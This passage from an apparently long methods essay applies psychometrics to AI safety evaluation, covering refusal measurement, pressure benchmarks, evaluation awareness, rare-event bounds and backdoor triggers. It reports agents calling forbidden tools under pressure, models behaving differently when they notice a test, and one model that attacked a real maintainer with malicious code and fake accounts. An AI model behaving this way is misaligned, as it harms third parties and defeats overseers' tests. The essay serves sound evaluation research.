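Gondil also sorted the requests by how often the model had refused them, and found that d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1 for requests the model refused only some of the time. Gondil attributes the drop to models losing the ability to discriminate near the boundary, but the sorting alone could produce all of it.

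Each request got three responses, one per wording, so a mixed request is one that the model refused once or twice. For requests refused exactly once, a model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings can be right at most two times out of three. GPT-5.2 was right 66% of the time in this group. A model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings also predicts refusal for equal shares of the refused and answered trials, because every request contributes one refused trial and two answered ones. Its hit rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, and d′ is zero. This means that a model that could predict exactly how often it refuses each request, but not which wording would cause a refusal, would score zero here.

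The comparison group has the opposite problem. It contains only requests that the model never refused, so it has no signal trials and no hit rate to measure. The log-linear correction turns zero hits in zero trials into a rate of one half, so d′ depends only on the false alarms. For GPT-5.2, whose predictions in this group were 96.4% correct, d′ is about 1.8. Gondil reports 1.78 and describes the fall to 0.51 as a 71% reduction, but the 1.78 is a product of the correction.

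A fair test would sort the requests using one set of answers and score the predictions on another. It would also compare each model's accuracy with the highest accuracy any predictor could achieve given that model's refusal rates.

Gondil's finding that almost no requests had refusal rates between 40% and 60% has a similar cause. With three answers per request, the measured rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A request that the model refuses exactly half the time would measure 33% or 67% in three cases out of four, and 0% or 100% in the fourth. The lack of rates near 50% is therefore not evidence that models shift abruptly from answering to refusing.

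*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence. Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google several thousand harmless requests once each. Whenever a model refused a request, Jordan repeated it to that model four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the repeated requests got a mixture of refusals and answers. The share rose to between 22% and 35% under a looser rule for responses on which the two judges disagreed. Most refusals seem to be repeatable, but the number of borderline requests depends heavily on the scoring.

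### What counts as a refusal

Changing the definition of refusal can reverse a ranking of models. Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals, with the models' predictions and answers unchanged, lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8% but barely changed Llama's, from 80.0% to 79.7%. GPT-5.2 often declines part of a request and helps with the rest, whereas Llama usually either declines or helps.

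Two careful definitions can also conflict. If a user asks for a fake review and the model offers marketing tips instead, this is a refusal under Jordan's rules, because the model did a different task, but safe help rather than a refusal under Gupta and Tanwisuth's. Suppose that a model flatly refuses 60 of 100 unsafe requests and declines another 20 while offering an alternative, and that it does each with 5 of 100 safe requests. Counting only flat refusals gives a d′ of 1.90 and a c of 0.70. Counting both kinds of response gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. This change in c is nearly twice the largest difference in c between kinds of system prompt.

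Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" is a less accurate way to identify refusals than reading the response. In Jordan's data, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. The method underestimated Claude Opus 5's refusal rate (7.0% against 11.5%) because its refusals tend to start conversationally. Model judges are also imperfect. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on whether a response to a harmful prompt was unsafe.

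Some refusals never come from the model. Providers run separate classifiers that can block a request before or during the answer. For Opus 5, the classifier blocked 34.6% of HarmBench requests and 17.4% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model itself refused a further 59.7% and 6.2%. Using HarmBench for the signals and OR-Bench-Hard for the rest, the treatment of blocked requests changes both parameters:

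| Blocked requests | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not refused | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | +0.65 |
| Left out | 91% | 8% | 2.8 | +0.04 |
| Count as refused | 94% | 24% | 2.3 | −0.43 |

The last row shows Opus 5 as users experience it, refusing readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth left out the blocked requests, so their results describe the model's own behavior, but only on requests the classifier let through. These two sets of requests are not matched either, so the values of d′ are only illustrative.

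A block can look like an ordinary answer, because when safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from responding, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. In one test of long tasks, the switch happened partway through and appeared only in a separate log entry, so anyone measuring refusal through such a service has to check the logs as well as the text.

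### A short protocol

1. Use matched pairs of safe and unsafe requests. "How do I read my wife's messages without her knowing?" could go with "How do I read my own messages on a phone I'm locked out of?" A question about keeping snoopers out would be too easy. *The Safety Operator* (2026) notes that models almost never refuse harmless prompts that openly ask for protection, but refuse about 18–20% of those that share keywords with a harmful partner and have an ambiguous, educational or narrative framing. XSTest has pairs of this kind, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also uses two other paired sets, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest.

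2. Check that the safe requests are hard enough. The six models in Jordan's test refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe requests, compared with 6% to 33% of OR-Bench-Hard. If a model refuses one safe request in 250, a second refusal lowers d′ by about 0.24. The refusal items in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation are another source of difficult requests. Have people check the labels too, because a request wrongly labeled safe turns a correct refusal into a false alarm.

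3. Write down the definition of refusal before running the test. It should cover partial answers, alternatives, clarifying questions, provider blocks and fallback answers. Keep these as separate categories so that you can calculate the results under both a strict and a broad definition. Use two judges from companies other than the tested model's developer, and have people label at least 100 responses, including plenty of the ambiguous ones.

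4. Repeat each request a few times at the sampling settings that users get, but spend most of the budget on more requests. In one of Jordan's comparisons with 60 requests, going from one answer per request to ten narrowed the 95% interval from ±12.9 to ±8.6 percentage points. With ten answers each, going from 10 requests to 60 narrowed it from ±19.4 to ±8.7. If you want to study borderline requests, choose them using one batch of answers and measure them on another.

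5. Report d′ and c with intervals, along with the two refusal rates. For a model that refuses 80% of unsafe and 10% of safe requests, 200 pairs with one answer each give 95% intervals of about ±0.3 for d′ and ±0.15 for c. With repeated answers, bootstrap whole pairs. When comparing two system prompts, use the same pairs for both and put an interval on the difference.

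## Measuring what triggers unsafe behavior

A model that behaves well in ordinary use may act unsafely when its situation changes, for example when a deadline approaches, when it detects that it is being tested, or when a prompt contains a phrase that someone trained it to react to. An experimenter can treat any of these changes as the stimulus and count unsafe acts as responses.

### PropensityBench: raising the pressure until the agent gives in

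*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) ran twelve models from 2024 and 2025 as agents in simulated workplaces. Each of the 979 scenarios gives the agent a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool by name and describe the harm it would do. The other tool is safe but always returns an error that the agent cannot fix.

The agent gets up to 12 turns at level 0, with no pressure. A message then raises the pressure, the agent gets up to 12 more turns, and so on up to level 12. In the series about time, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages progress from automated notices to demands from senior executives. Five other series concern money, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of power and weakening oversight. A run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or gets through level 12 without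 calling it.

On average, the models called the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the end of the series. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate (10.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest (79.0%). Pressure raised o4-mini's rate only from 7.8% to 15.8%, but when the forbidden tool had an innocent-sounding name, with the same warnings attached, the model's final rate was 59.3%.

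PropensityBench uses what psychologists call an ascending series, in which the stimulus starts low and rises until the observer responds. The weakness of such a series is that earlier steps can affect later responses. The agent keeps the whole conversation in its context, so by level 8 it has read eight increasingly urgent messages and may have seen the safe tool fail many times. A forbidden call at level 8 could be due to the current message, the earlier ones or the failures.

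The series also gives the agent 13 opportunities to misbehave instead of one. The last column of this table shows the final rate that would result if the risk at level 0 simply repeated at every level, with no effect of pressure:

| Model | Level 0 | By level 12 | Level 0 risk repeated 13 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
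| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |

The last column assumes that every scenario is equally risky. If some are riskier than others, repetition produces a lower final rate, because the riskiest scenarios end early. Repetition alone therefore can't raise a model's rate above the value in the last column. Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeds that value, so its risk must have risen at later levels. GPT-4o's tenfold increase is almost exactly what repetition would produce with equally risky scenarios. But its scenarios differ in risk (the final rate was 28.2% in biosecurity and 57.7% in cybersecurity), so pressure or repeated failure probably added something, though the totals don't show how much.

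Sehwag and colleagues report that models often called the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message, in more than 90% of cases for GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B. The count for Qwen probably includes calls made after the opening task message, because Qwen called the tool in 57.8% of scenarios before any pressure message arrived and in only 75.2% altogether. A neutral reminder might also have prompted many of the calls, so these figures are not clear evidence that the pressure messages matter.

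The average level at which models gave in is also misleading, because it excludes runs in which the model never gave in. The average is 5.8 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for o3, which makes GPT-4o look more resistant, but o3 had far more of the excluded runs. If those runs count as level 13, the averages are about 9.7 for GPT-4o and 11.9 for o3. A more informative measure is the share of remaining runs in which the model gives in at each level. If the model gives in at level 0 in 5 of 100 runs and at level 1 in 10 of the remaining 95, the shares are 5% and 10.5%.

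An experimenter could measure the effect of the level 8 message on its own by starting new conversations that contain it and the same number of failed tool calls, but none of the earlier messages. Another set of runs could replace all twelve pressure messages with neutral reminders. Comparing these with the ordinary runs would separate the effect of pressure from the effects of repeated messages and failed tool calls.

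### Claimed authority and orders to answer

Two forum posts from 2026 report pressure experiments with apparently different results. One measured how often seven models accepted a wrong claim as the authority of its source varied, and acceptance followed an S-shaped curve. The 50% threshold ranged from 0.68 on the authority scale for Llama 4 Scout to 2.11 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The other experiment asked eight models about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country, and varied how strongly the system prompt pushed for an answer:

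| System prompt | Invented answers |
|---|---|
| No push to answer | 12.4% |
| Try to answer even if uncertain | 9.3% |
| Answer directly, and never admit to not knowing | 35.3% |
| Always answer, and never refuse | 46.3% |
| Models that refuse face shutdown | 48.5% |

The paper describes this as a cliff rather than an S-shaped curve because most of the change comes when the prompt forbids the model to admit ignorance. However, five prompts are too few to tell a cliff from a steep S-shaped curve. If the prompts are equally spaced, an S-shaped curve that rises from about 10% to 49% passes within 4 percentage points of every measured rate. If the step to the third prompt is twice as large as the others, a gentler curve passes within about 2 points. Nobody knows the true spacing, so these data can't show which shape is correct.

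The threefold difference in the authority experiment also depends on how the scale is numbered. If the lowest level were 1 instead of 0, the thresholds would be 1.68 and 3.11, a ratio of 1.9. The order of the models would stay the same.

The scales could therefore explain most of the apparent disagreement about shape, but they do not explain why the third prompt had such a large effect. That prompt gives a firmer order and also removes an acceptable answer. Four prompts would separate the two changes: a mild and a firm request to answer, each with and without permission to say "I don't know". If the firm request has little effect when "I don't know" is still allowed, the prohibition is the cause.

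The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented nothing under either the first or the fourth prompt, while Llama 3.3 70B's rate of invention rose from 1.7% to 68.9%. But Llama 3.3 70B was the most resistant of the seven models to false authority, so a model with a high threshold for one kind of pressure may have a low threshold for another.

The point at which the curve levels off may also depend on the topic. The shutdown threat added 2 points to the invention rate in geography, but 26 points when the questions concerned invented drugs, court cases and hardware. The 26-point figure is uncertain because the two automatic scorers agreed little better than chance on those answers (κ = 0.08).

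### When the model notices the test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness" and often measure it with a probe on the model's internal activity.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such a probe for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They derived it from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator, then applied it to real user conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 in every model. An AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, so a probe at that level would misclassify many individual prompts.

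The AUC is hard to interpret for two reasons. Benchmark questions differ from user conversations in topic and style, so a probe could separate them without detecting anything about being tested. Picking the best of dozens of layers also favors high values, and in some models other layers scored below chance. Using the same requests in both settings and choosing the layer on separate data would address these problems.

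*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes work better in larger models. It covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and fits a power law to the distance between the best layer's AUC and 0.5. On this measure, an AUC of 0.3 counts the same as one of 0.7, although a probe with an AUC of 0.3 gets the two settings backwards. Larger models usually have more layers, which raises the best value even if awareness stays the same. The fit also leaves out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. The power law can't continue indefinitely, because the distance can't exceed 0.5.

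The simplest check for evaluation awareness is to read a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses a lot of it. In the experiments of Heidari and colleagues, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no such remark, and the correlation between the remarks and the probe's score didn't exceed 0.19 in any model or layer. Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining runs are free of evaluation awareness.

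Noticing a test can change a whole psychometric function. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it notices a test, and that extreme pressure makes the test easier to notice:

| Pressure level | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves if it does not notice the test | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Notices the test | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Measured misbehavior | 11% | 40% | 44% | 20% |

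The true threshold is 4, but the measured rate never reaches 50% and falls at high pressure. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model resists strong pressure especially well. Noticing the test can also lower the measured threshold, because a model may act with less restraint when it treats its victims as simulated.

### Telling a model that its target is real

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is about a case of this second kind. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 hacking challenges with internet access. The model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In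 its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas".

If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the episode in a simulation, starting from the model's own summary of its work just before the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

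The number of additions is the stimulus level, and the experiment measures two responses, the model's answers about the attack and whether it attacks. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so the threshold for its answers was about four. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions, so its attacks had no threshold in this range. An experiment that measured only the answers would have suggested that a few clear facts were enough to make the model safe. PropensityBench found a similar gap between answers and actions. The models it tested answered more than 99% of the time that the forbidden tool was not allowed.

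Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, 95% interval about 3% to 31%). The direct order worked far better than the 16 earlier additions, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have worked without them.

They also built 100 simulated scenarios to compare eight models. The percentages show how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

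| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had rates of 0%, but their reasoning for not going through with an attack differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often in an easier environment.

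The improvement in newer Claude models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. Their lower rates of misbehavior could come from better alignment, from noticing the test, or from both. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might have behaved differently with a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model suspects a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated.

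An experimenter can also measure how far test cues move the threshold by running the same pressure ladder with few cues and with many. If the two curves differ, the curve with few cues is the better guide to ordinary use, but it may still overstate the model's safety, because no simulation removes every cue.

### Rates too low to observe

The 50% point is convenient to measure because trials near it give the most information, as in the six-level payment example. For serious harm, though, it is too high a target, since nobody would deploy an agent that attacks strangers half the time. A developer needs to know the pressure at which the rate of harmful behavior reaches 1% or 0.1%, or whether the rate stays below that in normal use.

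Suppose that a model misbehaves in none of 300 trials. If its true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The approximation 3/n works for any reasonably large number of trials. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an event, and bounding it at 0.01% takes about 30,000. A clean result in 300 trials only bounds the rate at about 1%, which could still mean 10,000 incidents a day in a system used a million times daily.

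The calculation also assumes independent trials that resemble real use. If the 300 trials are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and half of the variance is between prompts, they are equivalent to only about 55 independent trials. The upper limit is then more than 5%.

Adaptive methods help only a little. The weighted staircase described earlier can keep trials near a 10% event rate, but a staircase aimed at 0.1% would produce about one event per thousand trials.

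It is tempting to measure the curve where events are common and extrapolate. The result then depends on the assumed tail. These two curves agree exactly at pressure levels 8 and 10:

| Pressure level | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative normal curve | 50% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| Logistic curve | 50% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.13% |

With 300 trials at level 6, the expected numbers of events are 7 and 10, too close to tell the curves apart, but at level 2 the predicted rates differ by a factor of 40. The normal curve reaches 0.1% at a pressure of 3.8 and the logistic curve at 1.7. Both could be wrong if the model occasionally misbehaves for reasons unrelated to pressure. With a guess rate of 0.5%, for example, the rate of misbehavior would not fall to 0.1% at any level. A bootstrap interval around the fitted curve does not include uncertainty about the curve's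 shape, because every refit assumes the same shape.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast how risk grows as a model receives more queries, rather than extrapolating to lower levels of a single stimulus. For each query in a test set, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. Even a probability of one in 100,000 is useful to know, although a few hundred sampled answers would almost certainly all be safe.

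The forecast depends on the riskiest queries because they cause most incidents. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a one in a million chance of eliciting the unsafe behavior, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If this pattern continued, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a one in 1,000 chance. Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to fit the upper tail of these probabilities and extrapolate to the number of queries expected in deployment.

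This method also depends on an assumed shape for the tail. Jones and colleagues suggest testing the tail's fit and estimating uncertainty as possible improvements. They also assume that the test queries resemble those in deployment, which developers can make more likely by drawing the queries from past usage or a small beta test. The main alternative is to search for prompts that cause the behavior. Such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss common ones by looking at the wrong kind of prompt. Forecasts and searches fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both when the harm would be severe.

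### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. Past usage gives little warning of one, because if ordinary users never type the trigger, the model's responses to them won't show the behavior. Researchers who know the trigger can still measure how much of it must be present for the behavior to appear.

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested a backdoor in a small model that judges whether reviews are positive or negative. When a three-word trigger phrase was added to the end of negative movie reviews, the model called them positive 99.23% of the time. With only one of the three words, the rate was 20.94%. The same model trained without the backdoor called 9.87% of the negative reviews positive when they contained the full phrase,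 which is the appropriate guess rate.

The single word had a small effect, raising the rate 11 percentage points above the guess rate, while the full phrase raised it by 89. One of the phrase's three words therefore had about an eighth of the full effect. Differences in z, which allow for the ceiling at 100%, give nearly the same proportion (0.48 for the word and 3.71 for the phrase).

The number of words kept is a poor stimulus scale, however. Another backdoored model responded to a four-word phrase, and the results depended on which words remained:

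| Part of the phrase | Negative reviews called positive |
|---|---|
| All four words | 100% |
| Three words, version 1 | 91% |
| Three words, version 2 | 64% |
| Two words | 88% |

One pair of words worked better than one of the sets of three. In another model with the same trigger phrase, one word alone succeeded 52% of the time and another only 10%. Testing just one partial phrase of each length could therefore produce a steep curve, a shallow one, or one that falls as words are added, depending on which words are chosen. A four-word phrase has only 14 incomplete versions that keep the words in order, so experimenters can practically test them all and report each rate. They should also keep the phrase's position fixed, since moving the complete three-word phrase from the end of the review to a random place reduced its success rate from 99% to 35%.

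Researchers can study triggers without eliciting harmful responses. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a known phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time. A language-identification program can score the responses, so experimenters can run many trials without needing a judge to decide whether each response is harmful.

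The experimenters used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler components called features, to find features that respond to the trigger. Ordinary translation requests served as controls, because a feature that responds to both may represent French rather than the trigger. At one layer of the larger model, the best features detected the French and German triggers with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed triggers and false alarms) of 0.946 each. But when the experimenters activated trigger features on prompts without a trigger, at most 95% of continuations were in French and at most 7% were in German.

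The difference may partly reflect how little German the models saw in training, but it still shows that a feature that detects a trigger well may not control the behavior. In other parts of the network, features often detected the trigger reliably, yet removing them rarely stopped the language switch. To check whether a repair has worked, a developer should measure the behavior again, with the full trigger and with parts of it, instead of relying on the internal detector.

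All these methods measure known triggers and do not find unknown ones. If a model behaves safely in 3,000 trials, the upper bound of 0.1% on its rate of unsafe behavior applies only to prompts like those in the test. The rate could be 99% on prompts that contain a phrase nobody thought to include.

A staircase can't search for the phrase either, because it needs a scale on which the response rate rises steadily toward the trigger. Adding candidate words one at a time gives only a weak signal. Even for the word that raised the rate from 9.87% to 20.94%, a reliable test would take about 70 reviews. Screening 10,000 words that way would take 700,000 reviews, produce hundreds of false positives, and probably miss a word like the one that had a rate of only 10% by itself. Raghuram and colleagues likewise warn that defenses may not work well if they try to reconstruct a trigger one word at a time.
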